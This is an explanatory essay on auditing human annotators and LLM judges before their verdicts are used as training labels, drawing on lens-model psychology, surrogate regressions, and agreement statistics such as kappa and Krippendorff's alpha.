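# Auditing annotators and graders with simple models before using their verdicts as ground truth

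## What is being audited, and why agreement alone does not settle it

Companies that build AI systems depend on judgements of their outputs. A person or another AI model scores an answer, or picks the better of two. Developers then train the next model on many thousands of these judgements, or use them to rank existing models. An evaluator is any person or model that supplies these judgements.

Auditing an evaluator means finding out what its judgements depend on before anyone uses them. An easy way to start is to fit a very simple formula to the judgements and see how many it predicts. If word count alone predicts most of an evaluator's choices, those choices may have little to do with quality.

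### How a verdict becomes training data

A verdict is a single judgement by an evaluator, and a label is a verdict stored as data. Human evaluators are usually called annotators, while a grader can be a human or a machine. Much of the training of chatbots uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the evaluator preferred. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Evaluators can also score responses one at a time, say from 1 to 5, and developers can turn the scores into pairs by matching the top response with a lower-scoring one. Some forms ask how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of five or eight steps,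 but training mostly discards that detail and uses only which response was preferred.

In the classic recipe the labels first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r$. The numbers are supposed to predict the evaluator's choice between responses A and B:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The only information the formula takes from the evaluator is which response won, so an evaluator who picked the longer answer for its length produces the same data as one who read both and found the longer one more accurate.

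Human labels are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. This is a large language model, the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots, instructed to score an output or choose between two. A prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness and accuracy and to disregard the order and length of the responses. One still has to measure whether the verdicts are independent of order and length.

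*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such judges, whose criteria typically stay implicit, from rubrics, which spell the criteria out. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric with ten criteria for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which takes little judgement to check. A later one requires engaging language, which takes much more, so deciding whether a response meets it is again a verdict by a person or a model.

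### Ground truth, and an essay marker

Ground truth is the record that counts as right when a model's output differs from it. Treating annotators' or graders' verdicts as ground truth therefore means counting every disagreement as the model's error.

Labels often cannot serve as ground truth. Lambert points out that the preferred response in a pair may be incorrect, since it only had to beat the other one. The usual way of validating an LLM judge, comparing it with humans, relies on the human verdicts being valid. Early studies mainly showed that the judges' verdicts correlate with human ones, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the human verdicts may not measure what they should either.

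Suppose a teacher marks school essays out of 100 for the quality of the argument and, without realising it, gives longer essays higher marks. She is the evaluator, and each mark is a verdict. The quality of the argument is the construct, the thing the mark should measure. A cue is anything about an essay that could influence the mark, such as the clarity of its thesis, the handwriting or the number of pages. The page count is also a surface cue, because someone could measure it without being able to follow the argument. Reliability is how far verdicts repeat, both when she marks the same essay again next month and when a colleague marks it. Validity is how far verdicts track the construct.

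Suppose that, for 200 essays the teacher has marked, the formula "40 plus 5 per page" nearly always gives a mark within three of hers. That formula is a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts an evaluator's verdicts from listed cues. For choices between two items, the surrogate is usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of cues into a probability. Psychologists have fitted formulas like this to human judges for decades, in the tradition of the lens model. The teacher's formula uses only length, so its accuracy is a reason to suspect that she marks by length, but it doesn't prove that she does. Pupils who argue well may also write more, in which case a careful marker would produce the same pattern.

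Reliability is much easier to check than validity but does not establish it, since a marker who gave every essay 60 would be perfectly reliable and useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this distinction. A valid evaluator's verdict should change when an edit changes the construct being measured, even if the edit is small, and should otherwise stay the same. The study applied both kinds of edit to scientific claims and asked seven LLM judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed the right answer. At cut-offs where at least 90% of the harmless edits had to leave the verdict unchanged, 94.5% did so, but only 31.9% of the edits that mattered changed the verdict. A robustness check that used only harmless edits would have passed these judges.

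### Three different faults

The teacher who prefers long essays relies on a surface cue. Her marks do depend on the essays, but on their length rather than their quality.

A colleague of hers follows a habit that ignores the essay. He gives nearly everything a 65 or, when he has to choose between two essays, picks the one on top of the pile. Position is a somewhat borderline case, because an auditor can measure it and list it with the surface cues. But it belongs with the habits, because a preference for the top essay stays the same however the content of either essay changes.

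*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports position bias in LLM judges that scored almost perfectly on repeat tests. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition. But when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repetition, and its first-position share was 12.5 points away from 50%.

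Graders can also be inconsistent, like a teacher who gives the same essay 58 on Monday and 71 on Friday. LLM judges have this problem too. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1 (temperature is a setting for randomness in a model's output).

It matters which fault a grader has, because averaging repeated marks reduces only inconsistency. If the erratic teacher marks every essay five times and takes the average, his swings largely cancel. But a preference for long essays, or for essays at the top of the pile, affects all five marks in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay graders, reports that averaging repeated calls made the scores stable but not more accurate.

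The same audit shows a problem with using correlation to test a grader. Two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1000 on the same essays. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so a harsh grader and a lenient one can both correlate well with human scores.

### Why evaluators with the same fault agree

Several evaluators can agree on a set of labels and still be wrong, even though their agreement is the standard defence of those labels. Suppose two teachers compare essays in pairs and both always choose the longer one. They agree on every pair, but if the longer essay is better in 60% of pairs, both are wrong on the same 40%.

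Suppose two careful but fallible teachers replace them. Each teacher picks the better essay 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. Their agreement rate is far lower than that of the graders they replaced, even though they are far more accurate.

If a third marker joins the two who favor longer answers, and she is right 90% of the time with errors unrelated to length, she will agree with them on only 58% of pairs. A supervisor who removes the marker who disagrees most would remove her. Agreement statistics correct for matches expected by chance, but not for a fault that all the markers share.

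So agreement is strong evidence only to the extent that evaluators err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far LLM judges do. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models that anyone can download, with two styles of prompt each. On 1,133 preference pairs the average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose votes would carry as much evidence:

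$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Using better judges did not make their errors independent. Three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, whose nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Much of this came from a shared tendency to wrongly answer "contradiction", which accounted for 51% of the confusions on those items, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole set.

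The consensus in these studies was still usually right. On a set of 400 pairs, the majority of the three strong judges matched the reference label 93% of the time. But because the judges' errors are correlated, a second and third vote add less confidence than they would if the judges erred independently. Correlated errors also don't prove that the judges rely on the same surface cue, since some items may be hard for everybody. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the weaker judges' errors, and the correlation among the strong judges hardly changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). They do not claim to know the cause, and counting more votes would not identify it.

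### People lean on form too

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to check human annotators for reliance on surface cues as well as for inconsistency. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that AI labels are the reverse. Taken literally, it would lead an auditor to check people only for inconsistency and AI graders only for reliance on surface cues.

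Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat) without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The evaluation had three rounds, with ten, seven and six prompts. In the first two rounds, the evaluators scored separate criteria on a five-point scale. In the third, they answered yes or no to whether there were errors and added a comment. Two analysts then judged the same answers before reading the evaluators' scores and remarks.

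The evaluators liked long answers, and they gave higher credibility scores to answers with long reference lists, even when the sources were poor or the links did not work. They rarely complained about irrelevant material. When one prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom and then moved the dates to mid-May, LeChat suggested three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would mostly be over. The evaluators also mixed up the criteria, so a correctness score might reflect their view of an answer's depth. On a question about a train journey, their three relevance scores were the lowest, middle and highest on the scale.

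This is a small, qualitative study. The evaluators came from a single research group and reported being overwhelmed by the workload, which may have pushed them towards shortcuts. Nobody fitted a surrogate model or varied the length of an answer while holding its content fixed, so we cannot tell from this study how many points an extra paragraph was worth.

Chen and colleagues gave simple predictors only the surface form of each pair of responses, and the predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Across five public label sets, they matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing between two options would match about half. The better responses may also have differed in surface form, but a judge could still score well against such labels without assessing quality at all.

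We can't assume that every evaluator rewards length. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the verdicts of 21 LLM judges, and it was less than 0.011 for every judge. They used one benchmark and one wording of the instructions, and they warn against generalising. Still, the audit has to identify which cue influences a given evaluator.

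### The order of the audit

Consistency comes first, because there is little point in explaining verdicts that do not repeat.

1. Measure how far the verdicts repeat, and how far they follow a habit.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the verdicts from a list of cues.
3. Search for features that influence the verdicts and that nobody listed.
4. Decide whether reliance on each cue is a fault, given the construct.
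5. Confirm the reliance by experiment, changing the cue and leaving the rest alone.
6. Apply the gate: a rule, written down before the audit, for which labels to use, repair, relabel or exclude.

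## What fifty years of modelling human judges established

Psychologists were fitting formulas to human judgments in the 1950s. They studied doctors, loan officers, admissions committees and weather forecasters, and usually had a record of what turned out to be true, which people who label AI outputs often lack. With that record they could tell how much of a judge's error came from inconsistency and how much from relying on the wrong cues.

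### The lens model equation

In the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, judges rarely observe the thing they are judging, so they have to infer it from cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates this with three pathologists who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated how severe each case was. The cues were nine features of the slides, and the true outcome was how many months the patient lived.

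A researcher who has the cues, the ratings and the outcomes can run two regressions on the same cues. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, one regression predicts the judge's verdicts $Y_s$ and the other predicts the true outcomes $Y_e$:

$$Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s \qquad\qquad Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

The $X_j$ are the cues, each $\beta$ is the weight on a cue, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the weighted sum doesn't predict. The regression for $Y_s$ is a surrogate model of the judge. The regression for $Y_e$ shows how the judge should have weighted the cues.

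Psychologists call the correlation between verdicts and outcomes the judge's achievement, $r_a$. It puts a number on validity. The lens model equation breaks it into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

When verdicts and outcomes are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Each is the sum of a prediction and a leftover, so the product has four terms. The two terms that multiply a prediction by a leftover average to zero, because least-squares regression makes the leftovers uncorrelated with every cue, and each prediction is a weighted sum of cues. The other two terms are the product of the predictions and the product of the leftovers. Each averages to the correlation between its two factors multiplied by their standard deviations. The predictions have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$ and correlation $G$, and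 the leftovers have standard deviations $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and correlation $C$.

- $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It is a property of the task, and a judge who only adds up these cues cannot do better.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones. A marker who rewards page count when only the clarity of the thesis matters has a low $G$, unless clear essays also tend to be long.
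- $R_s$ measures how closely the verdicts follow the judge's own formula. Psychologists usually call it consistency, but it also falls when a perfectly steady judge follows a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce.
- $C$ is the correlation between the leftovers. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something valid that the formulas miss, such as an unlisted cue or a telling combination of cues.

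In this invented example with two graders, $R_e$ is 0.8 and $C$ is zero. The last column assumes that everything each grader's formula does not predict is random and independent from one marking to the next.

| | $G$ | $R_s$ | Achievement | Achievement of the surrogate | Achievement of five marks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.456 | 0.48 | 0.475 |
| Grader 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.618 |

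The two graders' marks match the truth about equally well, but grader 1 applies poor weights very steadily, while grader 2 applies good weights erratically. Using five marks instead of one therefore helps a lot with grader 2 and hardly at all with grader 1.

The surrogate column sets $R_s$ to 1 because a formula always gives the same answer to the same cues. That leaves $G R_e$, which is 0.6 × 0.8 for grader 1 and 0.9 × 0.8 for grader 2. A formula fitted only to grader 2's marks would therefore grade far better than grader 2 does.

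### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Psychologists call this replacement judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap that resamples data. The method appeals to people who have verdicts but no outcomes, because fitting the formula requires only the verdicts.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when it should help. Subtracting the judge's achievement from the surrogate's gives

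$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The surrogate removes the judge's noise but also discards any valid judgement the weighted sum could not capture. Which effect is larger depends on the judges and the task.

Goldberg compared 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience with linear models of their own judgments. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using a profile of each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients' hospitals had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended on the others, so the task should have been hard for a weighted sum. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then checked both the psychologist and the regression against them.

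The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical surrogate's correlated 0.31. The surrogate was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the surrogates to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons, so their advantage did not come from being tested on the same profiles they were fitted to.

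Goldberg's averages also illustrate the equation with real data. With $G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77 and $C$ = 0.08, the first term is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05. Their sum matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging. The gain from modelling was small because the clinicians had some valid judgement outside the formula, which the surrogate lost.

The average rating of all 29 clinicians correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than a model of one clinician did. Averaging raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89 but $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72, so it removed much of the noise and barely changed the weights. A surrogate of the average rating did slightly worse, at 0.33, since there was little noise left to remove. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses, using the same 11 scores, reached 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 comes from weights that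 the clinicians shared, which neither averaging nor modelling could correct.

A year later Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for a university admissions committee. *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the 1971 paper, reports how well different predictors correlated with students' later performance. The correlation was 0.19 for the committee's own ratings, 0.21 for undergraduate grades alone, 0.25 for a surrogate of the committee, and 0.40 for a regression fitted to the later outcomes. If the surrogate and the regression used the same cues, the lens model equation gives a $G$ of 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. Noise lowered the committee's accuracy, but poor weights lowered it more.

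All of these correlations are probably too low, because only admitted applicants could go on to have a record, and the committee's may be the most understated because the committee chose whom to admit. The outcome being predicted was also a human judgment, since faculty members rated the students' performance on a five-point scale, as Alpha Architect explains. Dawes's later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, likewise describes the study as predicting faculty ratings. The 0.40 therefore measures how well a formula could predict the faculty's opinion of a student, and any bias in those ratings would be treated as truth.

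### How general the result is

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006, with almost 320,000 judgements. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues used a stricter selection of 31 studies with 49 tasks and corrected the results for measurement error.

| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | Kaufmann and colleagues, after correction |
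|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Surrogate's achievement, $G R_e$ | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The collections differ mainly because Kaufmann and colleagues left out tasks in which people could learn from feedback. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, achievement averaged 0.60 in tasks that allowed learning and 0.44 in those that did not.

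The correction uses an old result that the observed correlation between two unreliable measurements equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.50 shows up as about 0.42. Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the reliability of the verdicts and outcomes, in some fields from typical values rather than from the study itself, and divided the observed correlations by this factor. They report that the correction raises the average gain from replacing judges with surrogates from 0.07 to 0.23. However, the 0.23 comes from subtracting the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the surrogates' corrected achievement (0.62). If both figures are corrected, the gain is 0.17.

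Surrogates therefore tend to be more accurate than the people they imitate, but in business tasks they were slightly less accurate before correction (0.47 against 0.50 for the judges). The average gain in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection was larger for novices (0.11) than for experts (0.01). The experts' $C$ was 0.17, against 0.03 for the novices, which suggests that the experts knew something the researchers' formulas left out.

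Most of these tasks were also much simpler than grading an AI's answer. About four in five came from the laboratory, and over half had only two or three cues. With more than three cues, $G$ averaged 0.71 instead of 0.88. In most tasks the experimenter gave judges the cues as numbers, while someone grading an answer has to extract them from the text. In the 40 tasks where judges had to do that, $C$ was 0.13 instead of 0.03, and the surrogate's advantage was 0.05 instead of 0.10. When a paper gave no value for $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which also favours the surrogate. A surrogate with a short list of cues will probably miss more of what a good annotator does than these averages suggest.

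### A close fit does not reveal how the judge thinks

Hoffman (1960) warned at the start of this research, in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, against concluding that people judge by adding up cues. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. The chemical formula is correct for both, so a chemist who knows only the formula cannot tell which mineral a sample is. Hoffman thought that an equation describes a judge in the same incomplete way.

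He gave an algebraic example. One judge might combine two scores as $X + Y$, and another as $\sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$. For positive scores the results are always identical, so no one could tell which formula a judge used, however many verdicts they collected.

The same thing can happen with an AI grader. Suppose a surrogate has two cues, the total number of words and the number of padding words, and the fit puts a positive weight on the total and an equal negative weight on padding. The grader appears to reward length and penalize padding. Another auditor counts only the words that are not padding and gets exactly the same predictions with one positive weight, but now the grader appears to reward substance and ignore padding.

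Weighted sums also fit nonlinear rules well. For example, a grader might accept an answer only if it is both correct and clear. Even if the grader applies this rule with perfect consistency, it is not a weighted sum, because clarity makes no difference when the answer is wrong. Yet if half the answers are correct, half are clear, and the two cues are unrelated, the best weighted sum of them correlates 0.82 with the verdicts. This $R_s$ would be slightly above the human average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection.

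A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the correct rule is not linear, as an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, described by Goldberg, shows. People learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, under a rule designed so that these cues interacted. After long practice, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, while a linear model of his answers correlated 0.89 with the correct answers.

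Hoffman took an example from a dissertation in which counselling psychologists judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. One psychologist said that some scores mattered to him only in pairs, and only if both were extreme, and that he mostly ignored scores near the average. Hoffman built a model that followed this description, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum reached 0.91. These correlations cannot show whether the psychologist was wrong about his own method or the weighted sum simply approximated a complicated method well.

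Repeated verdicts help show whether the part that the formula misses is noise. Hoffman had two people judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then repeat the task several days later. For one judge, the formula's predictions correlated 0.948 with the verdicts, and the two rounds of verdicts correlated 0.876 with each other. For the other judge, the figures were 0.829 and 0.836. Dividing the first figure by the square root of the second shows how well the formula captures the repeatable part of the verdicts. The result for the first judge is just over 1, so the formula captured everything that repeated. The result for the second is 0.907, which leaves about 18% of the repeatable variation unexplained. An auditor would have been wrong to treat everything the formula missed as noise, because the second judge was doing something systematic that the weighted sum didn't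 capture.

Still, a simple model of a judge can be useful in an audit even if it doesn't reproduce how the judge thinks. If a formula can predict the essay teacher's marks from page count, that is a reason to check them more closely, however she arrives at them.

### A reward model is also a model of the judge

Training a reward model is also judgmental bootstrapping, since the model learns to predict evaluators' verdicts and is then used in their place. The model is a large neural network that takes the whole text as input instead of a short list of cues, so it can learn combinations that a weighted sum would miss. But like Goldberg's regressions, it is trained only on the verdicts, without data on whether they were correct.

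Random errors in an annotator's choices shrink the gap between reward scores, while a consistent bias can change which response scores higher. Suppose an annotator always recognises the better of two responses but clicks the wrong one at random in a fifth of pairs. Under the formula that turns reward scores into probabilities, the best-fitting scores put the better response about 1.4 points ahead, which corresponds to an 80% chance of being chosen. The gap is smaller than a perfect annotator would have produced, but the order is right, and with enough pairs the reward model would pick the better response more reliably than the annotator did. If the annotator instead always chooses the longer response, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher, and more pairs from the same annotator only reinforce that bias.

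Using many annotators helps only with faults they don't share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning to this effect from Cronbach and Gleser, about computers that imitate personnel officers' decisions.

Developers often test a reward model by how many held-out labels it predicts. This test is closer to $R_s$ than to achievement, because it measures agreement with the evaluators rather than with the truth. Grader 1 in the invented example would look like an excellent source of labels by this measure. An auditor can estimate $R_s$ and the evaluator's weights from verdicts alone, but estimating $G$ requires at least a sample of items whose right answers someone has established by other means.

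### The lens model applied to LLMs

Replacing or averaging judges helps most when the judges are noisy, and LLM judges often are not. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) notes that people apply their weights less consistently as the number of cues grows, while LLMs are often steadier annotators. An LLM judge is therefore more like grader 1 than grader 2, and most of what can go wrong will be in the weights it gives the cues.

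Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured such weights for LLMs that make decisions on behalf of an organisation. They fitted one logistic regression to the organisation's past decisions and another, with the same cues, to an LLM's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If the cues were uncorrelated and on the same scale, this would equal $G$ for the two weighted sums. However, the benchmark is the organisation's past decisions, which may have been wrong.

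The first comparison used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on whether someone had been denied a fair trial, with 45 yes-or-no cues per case. Across ten LLMs, the similarity between the model's cue weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini), and models with weights closer to the court's also agreed with more of its decisions. GPT-5.4-mini had coded the cues from the case texts, so its lead may come partly from working with its own reading of the cases. A weighted sum of the cues predicted the court's decisions only moderately well, so the comparison leaves out much of the legal reasoning.

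In the other test, five LLMs judged whether applicants in an old German dataset were good or bad credit risks. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the LLMs were right 44–54% of the time, which is about chance, while a regression fitted to the bank's decisions was right 71.5% of the time. Each LLM weighted the cues consistently. Given one application that an LLM had approved and one it had rejected, a regression on the cues could pick out the approved one more than 90% of the time for every model. But the LLMs' weights had almost nothing in common with the bank's (cosines between −0.25 and 0.06). Models with similar accuracy also approved very different shares of applicants. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and was right 52.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and was right 48.3% of the time.

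Weller and Barkett then tried to correct the models' weights with instructions. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's cosine by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Describing how a model's own weights differed from the target was less reliable. It helped Haiku about as much, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's cosine by 0.35 on the court cases and led Grok to approve 99.5% of applicants on the credit cases. Karelaia and Hogarth had found something similar in people. Judges improved more when they learned how the cues related to the outcome, but there was no evidence that learning their own weights, or the right answer after each case, helped.

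The credit data also show why a mismatch is not always a fault. The bank's past decisions had weighted applicants' sex and marital status, and whether they were foreign workers, about as heavily as how long they had been in their job. When the prompt described the bank's weights, the LLMs adopted its emphasis on the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the amount. They did not do so for sex and marital status, and four of the five gave foreign-worker status less weight than before. Weller and Barkett cannot say whether safety training caused this or the models are bad at adopting an arbitrary set of weights.

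## Measuring consistency and habit first

When a surrogate gets a verdict wrong, the verdict may be noise or may follow a rule the surrogate cannot represent. Hoffman could tell these apart only because his two judges had done the task twice. An auditor therefore needs repeated verdicts before fitting a surrogate, plus a few other kinds of data that are easy to collect at the start and hard to recover later.

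### What to collect

Blind repeats are items that an evaluator judges twice without knowing it. People may remember an item, so they should see it again days later, mixed in with new items. An LLM judge normally has no memory between calls, but the software that runs it may store an answer and return it for an identical request. Norman and colleagues switched this storage off so that every repeat was a fresh judgement. They ran their judges at temperature 0. An auditor should use the temperature that will produce the actual labels, because consistency at 0 is weak evidence of consistency at 1.

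Some repeats of preference pairs should keep the two responses in the same order, and others should swap them. Verdicts that change between identical showings are inconsistent, and any further changes after a swap come from position. Norman and colleagues compute both position bias (how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%) and flip rate (the share of pairs in which a different response wins after the swap). A judge that favours the first response on half of the close pairs and the second response on the other half has a high flip rate but no position bias, so it's worth reporting both.

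Some items also have to go to more than one evaluator. If one teacher marks all the essays from one school and a colleague marks all those from another, low marks at the second school could mean weak essays or a harsh colleague, and no statistic can separate the two explanations. The teachers don't all have to mark every essay, as long as the first shares some essays with the second, the second shares some with a third, and so on.

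An anchor set is a fixed group of items that every evaluator scores again on a schedule, ideally with correct answers established separately. It shows whether an evaluator has changed. This is especially important for LLM judges, because a provider can update or withdraw the model behind a name. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, every judge scored the same 12 essays at intervals during data collection. Partway through, requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, all began to fail because its provider had retired it for accounts like the researcher's.

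### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who both choose response A most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader had kept the same overall rates but chosen independently. Suppose two graders agree on 80% of pairs and each chooses A 70% of the time. By chance they would both choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both choose B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the graders achieved 22 of the 42 percentage points available above chance. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". These bands are conventions and don't show whether the labels are good enough for a given use.

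Kappa can be low even when graders rarely disagree. If two graders each chose A 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of pairs, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.16. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three senior law students to rate GPT-5.4's analysis of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The students agreed 97% of the time on whether a given step of the legal test was present, but their kappa was 0.14 because the step was nearly always present.

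Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two evaluators, to missing verdicts and to numerical scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement after shuffling all the verdicts among the items. The auditor chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. With unordered categories, alpha for the two graders above would also be about 0.52.

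Raina and colleagues had three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rate the same kind of output as the students, on the same scales. The judges agreed with each other more than the students did on how thoroughly each step was argued, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But each judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges consistently follow a pattern that the models share, and that they cannot replace human evaluation.

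I would put less weight on the gap between the two alphas than that conclusion suggests.

The students' scores clustered near the top of the scale, and 87% of them were within one point of each other. With so little variation, alpha can be low even when raters nearly agree. The judges did not agree more than the students on every criterion: on conciseness, their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. The students' average is also a noisy benchmark. Treating 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings gives about 0.23 for the average of three. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48, which makes GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 less poor than it first appears.

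Kappa also detects harshness and leniency, which correlation misses. Han and colleagues compared 54 LLM judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of them also had a kappa with the annotators about as high as the annotators' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801.

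Comparing kappa with raw agreement requires care. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 verdicts, and found that on MT-Bench kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance matches among three labels (A, B and tie). But if chance agreement were one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report. Much of the gap probably comes from comparing different sets of pairs, because their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called ties and their kappa appears to include them.

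### The sample changes the answer

A reliability figure depends on the items as well as the evaluator. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a statistic that measures how far the yes-or-no items on a checklist vary together. It appeals to some developers because it requires neither repeated judgments nor correct answers. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have received nearly the same mediocre score, so KR-20 does not measure the judge's reliability here.

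Zhu then simulated judges that all erred on 4.72% of verdicts, as Haiku had, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they differed widely.

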